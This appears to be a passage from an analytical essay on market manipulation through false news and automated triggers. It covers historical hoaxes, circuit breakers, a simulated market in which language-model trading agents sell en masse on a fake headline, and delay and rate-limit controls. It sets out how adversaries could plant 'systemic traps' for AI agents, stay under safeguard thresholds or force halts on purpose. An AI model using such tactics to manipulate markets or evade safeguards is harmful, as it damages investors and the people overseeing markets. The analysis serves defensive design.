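Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, had bet against Emulex shares at about $80, and by 24 August 2000 he was losing over $97,000 because the price had risen above $113. According to the SEC (2000), a press release service where he used to work sent out his forgery at 9:30 the next morning. It announced an accounting investigation, the chief executive's resignation and a restated loss. At 10:13 a news service put it in a headline. Over the next 16 minutes 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00. Nasdaq halted trading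 at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false.

The SEC dates the start of the plunge to the headline, which came 43 minutes after the release. According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), several news organisations republished the forgery, so a reader could have seen the story in more than one place even though it came from one source.

Trading resumed the same day, and the shares closed at $105.75, above the $103.94 at which the plunge had begun but below the previous day's price of over $113. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) reports that investors who sold during the fall lost $110 million, more than 450 times Jakob's profit of $241,000. Only about $54,000 of that profit came from the fall. He made the rest by buying 3,500 shares near the bottom, knowing that the news would soon be corrected, and selling them after the recovery.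 He received 44 months in prison.

The Associated Press tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013 (KQED, 2013). The Dow Jones index dropped 143.5 points, or 0.98 percent, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The news agency denied the story almost immediately from another account, and a White House spokesman confirmed that the president was unhurt. Share prices recovered fully within three or four minutes.

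Part of the fall may have come from buyers leaving. Dennis Dick, a Las Vegas trader, told Carrier Management (2013) that high-frequency traders cancel their orders "on even one little tweet" and have no duty to stay. If he was right, the tweet raised g as well as supplying x, because each sale then met fewer buyers. In Gambini's *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (2015), the media scholar Tero Karppi warned of unpredictable consequences when computers act on what spreads on Twitter faster than people can respond. His account is an interpretation of the event and doesn't measure how much of the selling came from programs.

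The market fell 1 percent after a tweet falsely reported that bombs had gone off in the White House and injured the president, which is not a large fall for such news. In 2010 the E-mini lost nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes without any news. The tweet is strong evidence that one false input can reach thousands of traders at once, but only weak evidence that the market then amplified its effect.

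### August 2024: an index made of quotes

An aggregated number can also jump when hardly anyone has traded. The VIX estimates how much the S&P 500 will swing over the next 30 days. The exchange company Cboe calculates it every 15 seconds from the prices of S&P 500 options. It takes each price as the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, so the VIX can change even if nobody trades the options.

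On 5 August 2024, after Japanese shares had fallen 12 percent, the VIX began its overnight session at 23.9, the same level as the previous day. Fifteen seconds later it was at 42, and by 8:30 a.m., an hour before the stock market opened, it was above 65. Before then, it had reached such levels only in the 2008 financial crisis and the first weeks of the pandemic. Futures on the VIX, which trade more actively than the options, stayed below 35.

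Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, trace the jump to the way dealers set their quotes. In their example, an option has a bid of 5 cents and an offer of 15, so the midpoint is 10. A dealer who fears a rush of buyers raises the bid to 10 and the offer to 30, which doubles the midpoint to 20 even though no one has bought anything.

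The effect was strongest for options that pay out only if the index falls very far. Their quotes are wide, they rarely trade, and the formula favours them. Each option's contribution is proportional to

ΔK × Q / K²

where K is the strike price (the index level at which the option starts to pay), ΔK is the gap to neighbouring strikes, and Q is the midpoint. Because of the square, an option with a strike of 3,500 counts about twice as much as one at 5,000 with the same midpoint and gap. Todorov and Vilkov attribute over 85 percent of the spike to put options, those that pay when the index falls, with strikes below the market. This resembles the neglected trading pool whose price an attacker can push cheaply to move a weighted mean. They add that Cboe's present method, adopted in 2003, was arguably meant to make the index harder to manipulate by depending less on any single option. Spreading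 the weight brought in options that hardly anyone trades.

In the SEC staff working paper *Demystify the Surge in VIX*, Li and Askanazi (2025) rebuilt the index from the original quotes. The former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers had called the surge somewhat artificial because illiquid options enter the calculation. An unusually large number of very low strikes had qualified that morning, but these added at most 6 points. Most of the surge came from higher quote midpoints. The option with a strike of 3,500, for example, had a midpoint of $0.70 on 2 August and $50.25 at 8:37 a.m. on 5 August.

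They also describe a filter in Cboe's method that publishes any rise in the index at once but delays falls of 0.5 points or more. The old value stays up in the meantime, which can be as long as five minutes when the market has not yet opened. The filter guards against false drops, which often occur when quotes vanish for a moment. At 6:26 that morning, the unfiltered figure fell to 34.58 while the last accepted value was 48.34. But the filter can also prolong a false rise, so one that lasted 15 seconds could stand for several minutes, long enough for a trigger that reads the index to act on it.

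Neither paper reports manipulation. Dealers were protecting themselves in a thin, one-sided market. Cboe acknowledged that thin trading had contributed to the surge but told Bloomberg (*Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market*, 2024) that mounting fear of contagion justified it.

The 2024 VIX spike did not set off a large cascade that day. Todorov and Vilkov warn that VIX spikes can reach other markets because many firms use the index to decide how much risk to carry. In February 2018, funds that trade VIX futures amplified a jump in the index because their rules make them buy as it rises. In 2024 those funds had smaller positions, and dealers' hedging probably dampened swings in share prices. Once the stock market opened and options trading picked up, the VIX fell quickly and ended the day at around 39.

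### October 2025: collateral priced on one exchange

A renewed threat by President Trump of tariffs on China triggered a sharp fall in cryptocurrencies on 10 October 2025, according to The Daily Hodl's *Binance Pays $283,000,000 Reimbursement To Customers* (2025). Exchanges and lending programs closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions (bets made with borrowed money), according to Armani's *Dune Digest 032* (2025). Each forced closure sells assets into a falling market, which lowers prices further and forces more closures.

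At Binance, the largest crypto exchange, a second loop ran inside the first. Customers there could back their bets with USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, or with WBETH and BNSOL, which represent ether and solana that their owners have locked up to earn rewards. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* explains that Binance valued this collateral by the tokens' prices on its own exchange, without checking markets with more trading. USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on the trading platform Curve. The other two fell even further. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* lists a low of $431 for WBETH, while ether never went below $3,435, and a low of $35 for BNSOL, while solana's low was $169.

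A customer owes $70,000 and has put up 100,000 USDe as collateral. At the price on Curve, the collateral is worth $100,000 and the loan is safe. At $0.65 it is worth $65,000, so the system closes the position. If the system sells the collateral on the same exchange, the sale also lowers the price used to value the next customer's collateral. A single local price acted as the aggregated score, and the sales it triggered lowered it further.

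Critics blamed Binance for the whole crash. Binance replied in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* that the wider market had reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, and that the three tokens moved away from their proper values only after 21:36. If those times are right, the collateral prices cannot have caused the main fall, but would have caused another wave of closures after it.

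The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs* reports that Binance paid about $283 million to customers whose collateral the system had marked down, for losses between 21:36 and 22:16. That is about 1.5 percent of the $19 billion, but the payment covers losses, while the $19 billion is the full size of the closed bets. Armani puts the period of wrong USDe prices at about 90 minutes, more than twice the window Binance compensated. Binance then added $300 million for customers who had suffered forced closures. It had acknowledged "technical issues", according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

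It is unknown whether anyone pushed the three prices on purpose. Rumours of an attack spread at once, and Binance dismissed them by pointing to the order of events, according to HODL FM's *Binance Compensates Users $283 Million After Depeg Event*. That order shows that the tokens' collapse did not start the market's fall, but somebody could still have used the fall as cover. One reason for suspicion is that Binance had announced days earlier that it would stop valuing WBETH and BNSOL by their market prices, which revealed that it was still doing so. But panicked selling in a thin market could produce the same prices, and 1Token guessed that one huge trader's forced closure had started it. No regulator or academic team seems to have published a reconstruction like those of 2010, so the timeline depends largely on the account of Binance, which paid the compensation.

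### Systemic traps

Agents built on language models play no role in the published accounts of these events, but researchers at Google DeepMind expect such agents to become a target. Their 2026 paper on traps for AI agents uses the term "systemic traps" for inputs meant to set off many agents together, so that the harm comes from their combined reaction rather than one agent's mistake. The paper forecasts an attack that could work if enough agents read the same inputs and respond alike, and it doesn't measure g for any market in which they trade.

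The forecast still looks far from coming true for large markets. Robinhood's customers held a little over $250 million in their agent accounts in late October 2026. If all of those accounts had sold everything in the same minute, they would have sold about an eighth of the $1.9 billion that the 2010 program sold before the futures price turned. Much smaller orders can move the price of thinly traded shares. The hedge fund founder Mingran Wang moved the official price of one company's certificates with orders of about $700 each, and a few dozen agents acting on the same false story could easily sell more than that.

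## Do circuit breakers stop it?

Two of the falls described above ended soon after an exchange halted trading. Nasdaq halted Emulex shares after the company denied the false release, and in 2010 the futures exchange's software paused the E-mini for five seconds. The software was applying a circuit breaker, a rule that temporarily halts activity when a price or other measure moves too far or too fast.

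A circuit breaker is itself a trigger, because it compares a number with a threshold and acts without anyone's approval. An adversary can therefore avoid it by staying within its limits, or set it off on purpose.

### Three designs

| Circuit breaker | What it measures | Over what period | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause in E-mini futures, as of 2010 | How far waiting stop-loss orders would move the price (limit: 6 index points) | The moment those orders would trade | No trades for 5 seconds, then trading resumes |
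| Limit Up-Limit Down, for single American shares | Gap from the recent average price (limit: 5 percent for large companies, 10 percent for most others) | Average over 5 minutes, then 15 seconds at the limit | No trades for at least 5 minutes, then a reopening auction |
| Market-wide halt in the United States | Fall in the S&P 500 (7, 13 and 20 percent) | Since the previous day's close | 15 minutes at each of the first two levels, the rest of the day at the third |

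The futures pause targets stop-loss orders that set each other off. During the five seconds, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders that name a price, which gives buyers time to place orders. Duffy (2010), the exchange operator's chairman, told Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that just before the pause on 6 May, several sellers sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second and the price fell 12.75 points. During that fall, a stop-loss order for 150 contracts moved the price from 1062 to 1058.25, which set off another of the same size that moved it to 1056. The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. Eastern time. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and three minutes later the price was 1097.

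Duffy gave the pause some of the credit for the recovery. The timing fits, since the futures stopped falling immediately, while many shares, which had no such pause, fell for minutes longer. But he also said that several firms were already buying at the low, and one event isn't enough to tell what would have happened without the pause. The large seller's program also kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW, so it sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts into a rising market. It did little harm once buyers had returned.

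Limit Up-Limit Down came after the 2010 crash and covers individual stocks. It bars a stock from trading outside a band around a reference price, the average price of its trades over the last five minutes. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent. If the best offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band and sellers are still waiting there after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend.

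Because the band follows the average, a slow fall can avoid triggering a pause. Suppose a large company's share falls evenly from $100 to $94 over four minutes. By then the average is $97.60, the bottom of the band is about $92.70, and trading continues. If the same selling arrives within ten seconds, the average is still close to $100, so the price can't go below $95 and a pause probably follows. Ignoring the 1 percent rule, a share could fall 2 percent a minute without reaching the band for as long as the selling lasted, losing 18 percent in ten minutes.

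Market-wide halts are much blunter. Duffy noted that the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 percent on 6 May 2010, but the threshold at that hour was 20 percent, so no halt followed. Thresholds are now lower, starting at 7 percent. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, counts one halt in 1997 and four within ten days in March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that after the 2020 halts, prices swung more and spreads widened just after trading reopened, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Manipulating one company's score will rarely move the whole index by 7 percent, so these halts matter mainly when a fall has already spread.

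South Korea also has a halt that applies only to program trading. When futures on its main share index have been down 5 percent for at least a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). People can keep trading, so in theory this suits automated selling better than a general halt. By late July 2026, the exchange had used these pauses 43 times that year on its main market, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008. Industry officials complained that shares often kept falling until a full circuit breaker stopped all trading, according to Lee's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026).

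The full breaker acts when the KOSPI has been down by more than 8 percent for over a minute. It stops trading for 20 minutes and then holds a ten-minute auction at a single price (Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026)). On 6 November 2026 it stopped trading at 9:03 a.m., the tenth use of a breaker that year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Investors were worried about real events, including the pace of data-center construction. Pausing the programs could not hold up the market because people also wanted to sell, but this is little evidence of how well a breaker would work against a false story that somebody corrects within minutes.

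### Halts that repeated or backfired

On 24 August 2015, American markets opened sharply lower after a fall in Asia. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of securities and trade like single shares, had the most trouble. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs had at least one Limit Up-Limit Down pause, and many had several. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, or about four each. The fund industry body ICI noted that some halts began within a minute of trading starting or resuming.

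Gerig and Murphy, economists at the SEC, traced the pauses to a surge of trading combined with a shortage of waiting orders. ETFs with the largest surges were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. The bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, yet 180 of the 231 paused ETFs in their sample first paused in those minutes.

An SEC report found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse. In response, NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* announced that one of its exchanges would let reopening auctions move prices further and would extend halts when buyers and sellers were far out of balance. The main exchange would stop accepting stop-loss orders. The wider auction limits suggest that some pauses repeated because auctions couldn't move prices far enough. A share would then reopen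 at a price that attracted too few traders on one side and soon hit the band again.

Many pauses also came from a poor choice of reference price. The exchanges later changed how they set a share's first reference price of the day when the share had not traded in the opening auction. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then fell by more than 75 percent. Smaller companies' shares still account for far more of the pauses, according to SEC staff. Anyone who builds a circuit breaker for an AI score also has to choose a normal level to measure from, and can make the same mistake.

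China's market-wide breaker lasted four trading days. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day at 7 percent (BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, 2016). On 4 January 2016 the index fell 5 percent, and within seven minutes of trading resuming it was down 7 percent, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). A broker quoted in the article said investors had rushed to sell because they expected a further fall. Three days later the market was open for only 14 minutes (World Economic Forum, *What just happened to China’s stock markets?*, 2016).

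The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman denied the breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that the "negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect". The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States, so after the first halt an ordinary further fall was enough to end trading for the day.

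### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Economists call this rush the magnet effect. A halt for the rest of the day would prevent investors from selling if the news got worse, so selling now becomes more attractive as the price nears the threshold. When many investors sell, the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled this argument mathematically and tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicted, when the market moved closer to its nearest threshold, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely, and trading increased. This evidence is hard to interpret because a market only comes near its threshold on days when it is already falling hard, and prices swing more on such days even without a threshold.

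Other studies found the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short trading interruptions on two large European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the limit, and that falling prices even began to recover. The WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading before the American halts of March 2020. Its members run the halts, so they have an interest in that result. Research on daily price limits for single shares is also split. Studies of Taiwan found that prices sped up toward the limit, mainly when rising (*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015)), while *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down in both directions.

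The length of the halt could explain much of the disagreement. A seller loses little by being locked in for a few minutes, but China's second threshold stopped trading for the rest of the day. Traders can only race to beat a limit they know about, and Clapham's results were the same whether or not the exchange published its limits, so the short halts in that study probably didn't worry traders much.

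Basing halts on better measurements might weaken the effect where it exists. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a halt triggered by how much the price swings attracts the price less than one triggered by the price level. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading. He saw no obvious signs of it before the March 2020 halts and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

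### A simulated market of trading agents

These studies concern markets in which people and conventional programs trade. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested the exchange pause on language-model agents. They measured how three fast, cheap models trade, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that make the same decisions.

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each managed 300 shares and received recent prices, its profit or loss, and either no headline or an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Wang and Saxena collected 324 answers from each model. When given the fake headline, Luna sold in 77 percent of cases and the other two models sold in every case. The models that sold nearly always sold the whole position.

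The models differed in how they responded to price changes without a headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had dropped 6 percent and the position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, unless its position was already losing money.

The models also faced four real hoaxes, and all three sold everything after the fake Emulex press release. After the false Associated Press tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90 percent of decisions. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324, usually explaining that the item needed confirmation. Gemini sold only 28 percent of the time when the tweet kept its original wording, which named Barack Obama, and many of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold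 96 percent of the time. A model could not recognize a new hoax from memory in this way.

The simulated market trades one stock for an hour. The stock's true value stays at $100, and value traders buy below that price and sell above it. Selling lowers the price, by up to five times as much after a volatile minute. Each agent decides once every four minutes, the delay Wang and Saxena measured for the TradingAgents design. The agents start their cycles at different moments. Ten minutes into the hour, the fake headline reaches about 14 of every 15 agents.

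A price fall of at least 5 percent counted as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150, 92 percent with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The other models' rates were within 8 percentage points of these. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

A single seller who spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent. Two hundred agents holding only 60,000 shares in total lower it more, because each sells everything in one order and all the orders arrive within one four-minute cycle, faster than the value traders can absorb them.

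These crashes need hardly any feedback. Luna's agents ignore price changes, so g in the feedback formula is about zero for them, yet the headline crashes their market almost as often. One post becomes a large push because hundreds of agents act on it together. Feedback did appear in a separate test, where a large outside seller lowered the price by 9.2 percent without any agents and by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. That implies a g of about 0.47 if feedback caused all of the difference.

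### What stopped the simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena then added Limit Up-Limit Down to the market. The fake headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the price never stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the share still lost 8.2 percent. They used the 5 percent band for large companies, but the simulated share has the depth of a thinly traded stock. Many such stocks have a 10 percent band, so the real rule would be even less likely to pause trading.

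The researchers also tested three controls inside the agents' own systems. The first is a freeze, which blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its usual one-minute swing within 60 seconds. It runs without input from the model. The second is a set of hard limits that cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. The third ignores a headline unless a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

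| Control | Fake headline | Seller spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes | Larger outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second source required | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze, hard limits and second source | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

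The freeze succeeds mainly because it is much more sensitive than the exchange pause. With the simulation's settings, the freeze triggers at three times the usual swing, or about 15 to 25 cents on a $100 share, while the exchange's band is $5 on each side. An agent's owner can set such a tight limit because the freeze stops only that agent, whereas no exchange could stop all trading over a move of a quarter of a percent.

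The hard limits are less effective against the fake headline because the agents sell before they have lost anything. Requiring a second source does not help when the agents react to prices, and it can also fail when they react to news. When another outlet copied the fake story and misled half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs.

The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on whether it stops an agent from trading or sells the agent's position. Wang and Saxena compared the first kind with ordinary stop-loss orders, which sell at the same 3 percent loss. With stop-loss orders, the share lost more than half its price in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits. The freeze did not help, because stop-loss sales bypassed it. In the larger outside crash, the price collapsed in all 150 runs that combined the freeze with stop-loss orders.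 The E-mini pause was built to interrupt this kind of chain of sales. Stop-loss orders are the most familiar protection for a single investor, but the same chain makes them dangerous when many agents use them on one share.

A sensitive freeze also fires when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents, which trade more. Raising the threshold from three to five times the usual swing lowered these averages to 0.2 and 1.5, and barely weakened the protection when the hard limits were also in place. The halts did not trap investors after true bad news. When the share's real value dropped by 8 percent, the price with the freeze and limits ended within 0.1 percent of the new value, without the overshoot described earlier.

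Timing mattered almost as much as the controls. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the share of runs in which 400 agents crashed the market fell from 100 percent to 13 percent, but with 600 agents it was 97 percent. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents and none with 400. Speeding up 400 DeepSeek agents to one decision a minute deepened the outside crash to 35.9 percent. Varied timing and slower trading therefore raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but an adversary with a widely read false story may well reach that many.

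The market's simplifications could make the simulated fall either too mild or too severe. The value traders always price the share at its true value of $100 and never leave. Real buyers can't tell at first whether an accounting scandal is true, and many withdrew in 2010, so a real fall could be deeper and last longer. On the other hand, a real fall could be smaller because every simulated agent holds the same share and trades without approval, while Robinhood asks customers to approve trades by default. The simulation also has no company to deny the story. The agents don't take halts into account, so the simulation can't show a magnet effect.

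Wang and Saxena also had Luna make each decision live, using prices that its own agents had moved. Nine of ten runs with 200 agents crashed, the same number as when the agents followed the measured decisions. Wang and Saxena estimate that crashing a share with five times the depth would take about 1,500 agents, roughly 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts in September 2026. Those accounts would all have to trade the same share on one model's decisions, which is a large assumption.

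### What the law already requires

Rules for conventional trading programs already require some controls outside the algorithm. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires checks on orders before they reach the market and a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

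Wang and Saxena found that none of the fifteen academic designs described a full set of such controls. Seven have published code, none of which enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code has neither. These research prototypes send no orders, so they break no rule, but a customer who connects one to a brokerage account trades without the missing controls. Banks may not be much better protected. In a Wolters Kluwer survey cited by Wang and Saxena, 72 percent of American banks lacked kill switches or failure reporting for their AI models.

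Full compliance with the rules would not stop the simulated headline crash. Each customer's order is for 300 shares that the customer owns, which would pass any credit check. The rules suit a single firm whose software malfunctions, as Knight Capital's did in 2012. A cap on order size would also let these small orders through. In 2010 the futures exchange rejected any single E-mini order above 2,000 contracts, according to Duffy, but the program that sold 75,000 contracts did so in smaller orders.

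A kill function is too late to stop an agent that sells its whole position at once, because there are soon no orders left to cancel. The broker sees the prices and all its customers' positions, so it could apply a freeze like the simulated one to every agent on its platform. Neither duty, as described here, requires that.

### A breaker for a price feed

In blockchain lending, a circuit breaker can protect the price itself. In *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, Xiong, Liu and Li (2026) simulated attacks on the price a loan contract reads. Without protection, the attack moved the price by 55.56 percent, which is how far the price in a simple trading pool falls when somebody sells the pool half as many tokens as it already holds. The deviation stayed under 5 percent when the contract had a time-weighted average and an adaptive circuit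 breaker, with further protections around it.

This result does not separate the breaker's effect from that of the averaging, which could account for most of the improvement. A price that is 55.56 percent too low for one minute lowers a ten-minute average by only 5.6 percent. A test of the breaker itself would need a longer manipulation. It would also need a real price crash, to measure how often the breaker keeps the contract from acting when it should.

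### An adversary who wants the halt

A loan contract cannot sell a borrower's collateral while a circuit breaker has paused it. A borrower whose collateral is losing value therefore has a reason to set off the breaker and block a sale that is due. The borrower can then wait for the price to recover and leave the lender with the loss if it doesn't.

A more sensitive breaker is easier to trigger deliberately. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, selling about 400 to 600 shares at once, no more than two agents hold, would be enough to start the ten-minute freeze. The seller would keep nearly all the money from the sale. Raising the threshold to five times the usual swing would increase the number of shares needed by only about two thirds. Wang and Saxena did not simulate such an attacker, but the agents' own trades were enough to trigger false halts in the same way.

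The same problem arises outside finance. Suppose a platform stops automatic suspensions whenever they exceed 500 in an hour, in case its abuse score is wrong. Someone who runs thousands of spam accounts could deliberately get just over 500 cheap ones suspended, which would stop further suspensions and protect the rest. The attacks in *JevBreak* exploit a similar safeguard, confidence thresholds that sent decisions to human reviewers.

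A trading halt in one place sends traders elsewhere, which an adversary can also exploit. Duffy told Congress that on 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading under a local rule, and orders went to electronic exchanges with fewer buyers, where some shares fell further. He wanted all exchanges to halt together. American exchanges now halt together for single shares and for the whole market, but a lending contract's pause does not apply to the exchanges where its collateral trades.

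The American and Chinese halts of 2015, 2016 and 2020 came during heavy real selling, so they don't show how often anyone would force a halt deliberately. An operator can make forcing one harder by keeping the threshold secret. Clapham's European data suggest that secrecy does little harm, because trading was as calm near undisclosed limits as near published ones. An adversary can still find a secret threshold by trial, though each attempt leaves a halt in the operator's logs.

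It matters which actions a circuit breaker stops. Freezing a trading agent usually delays its trades by a few minutes, but freezing a liquidation can cost a lender the whole loan. When its price feed looks wrong, a lending contract could therefore stop new loans but keep selling collateral at a slower pace, so that a borrower who forces the halt gains much less.

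## Do holding periods and rate limits help?

Holding periods make a system wait before it acts, and rate limits cap how much it reads or does in a given time. Both work earlier than a circuit breaker, which stops activity after a number has moved too far. Each of these measures makes some attacks harder, but a few of them make other attacks easier.

### What each control makes harder

In the earlier example, eleven scorers rate a company's danger at 0.4 on a normal day and trigger a sale at 0.55. With a plain delay, the sale goes out ten minutes after the score crosses the threshold. Pushing the score over the threshold for one minute still causes a sale, unless a person or program learns that the signal was false and cancels the sale within those ten minutes.

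A persistence rule also requires the score to stay at 0.55 or above for the whole ten minutes. An adversary then has to push the score for ten minutes, whereas three minutes were enough to defeat a ten-minute average. The rule helps much less against an adversary who has captured only a few scorers. Three captured scorers already needed all ten minutes to move the average, and they need the same ten under the persistence rule. The rule mainly stops short bursts from a source that the adversary controls briefly, such as a hijacked news account.

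Persistence rules also make it easier to block a sale that is due. Suppose the company is in trouble and all eleven scorers report 0.6. One captured scorer that reports 0 lowers the mean to 0.545, just under the threshold. It only has to do this for one minute in every ten, because each dip restarts the count. If the trigger used a ten-minute average instead, the scorer would have to report 0 for all ten minutes to block the sale. An operator can compromise by requiring a high score in eight of the last ten minutes. An attacker would then have to keep the score high for eight minutes to force a false sale, or low for three minutes in every ten to block a justified one.

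Hysteresis means using one threshold to start an action and a different one to stop it. For example, a platform might restrict a user when their score reaches 0.55 and lift the restriction when it falls to 0.45. With a single threshold at 0.55, an adversary could switch the restriction on and off by moving the score between 0.54 and 0.56. The second threshold forces the adversary to move the score five times as far. But hysteresis can also make the effect of a brief push last. If the platform lifts restrictions only below 0.35, a user who normally scores 0.4 and is pushed above 0.55 for one minute stays restricted until staff step in.

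| Control | Example | Attack it makes more expensive | Attack it leaves cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delay | Sell ten minutes after the crossing | A lie that somebody refutes within ten minutes | A lie that nobody checks |
| Persistence rule | Sell if the score stays high for ten minutes | A short burst from a hijacked source | Blocking a due sale with one dip every ten minutes |
| Hysteresis | Start at 0.55, stop at 0.45 | Switching an action on and off repeatedly | A single push |
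| Cap on inputs | Count one post per account per hour | Flooding the feed from a few accounts | One alarming item |
| Cap on actions | Sell at most 5 percent on one unconfirmed claim | A single push that causes a large loss | Many separate claims |

### How long should a system wait?

The best length for a delay depends on how quickly lies collapse and how much waiting costs when the signal is true. Suppose people refute false signals at a constant rate m per minute. The chance that a false signal is still standing after τ minutes is then e^(−mτ). Let pₐ be the share of signals that are attacks and pₜ the share that are true, G the cost of a successful attack, and d the cost of each minute's delay on a true signal. The expected cost per signal is

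C(τ) = pₐ G e^(−mτ) + pₜ d τ

One more minute of waiting saves about m pₐ G e^(−mτ) in attacks and costs pₜ d in late reactions. The savings shrink as τ grows, so the best delay is the point at which the two are equal:

τ* = (1/m) ln(pₐ G m / (pₜ d))

If the logarithm is negative, even the first moment of waiting costs more than it saves, and the best delay is zero.

The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 gives a rough estimate of m. Wang and Saxena note that a trading desk staffed by people had about three minutes to flag the tweet, which suggests an m of 1/3 per minute, though one hoax is weak evidence for a rate. If 1 percent of signals are attacks, a successful attack costs $1,000,000, and each minute of delay on a true signal costs $500, the best delay is about 5.7 minutes. It lowers the expected cost per signal from $10,000 to about $4,300, of which $2,800 comes from reacting late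 to true signals and $1,500 from attacks that nobody refuted in time.

If each minute costs $5,000 instead, the best delay is zero. The first minute of waiting would save at most $3,300 and cost $4,950.

| Cost of each minute's delay on a true signal | Best delay if 1% of signals are attacks | Best delay if 10% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 12.6 minutes | 19.8 minutes |
| $500 | 5.7 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
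| $1,500 | 2.4 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| $5,000 | 0 | 6.0 minutes |

The right-hand column matters because the adversary chooses how often to attack. If an operator drops the delay after seeing few attacks, attacks may become more frequent and make the delay worthwhile again.

The adversary also influences m by choosing the lie. In the $500 example, if a story takes an average of 16 minutes to refute, which is how long the Emulex headline stood before trading stopped, the best delay is 3.7 minutes, and it reduces the expected cost by only about 2 percent. If the average is longer than about 20 minutes, waiting isn't worth it. So a holding period works well against a claim that its subject can deny at once, such as an explosion at the White House, and badly against a claim about a secret investigation.

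News traders have a further reason to resist delays, because true news loses the most value in the first minute. If a true story is worth D to a trader and loses that value at a rate k, a delay of τ costs D(1 − e^(−kτ)) instead of dτ. When k is larger than m, so that true news loses value faster than people refute lies, no intermediate delay is best. The trader should act immediately if pₐG is smaller than pₜD and ignore such news if it is larger. A five-minute delay gives up most of the value of true news and still lets some lies through.

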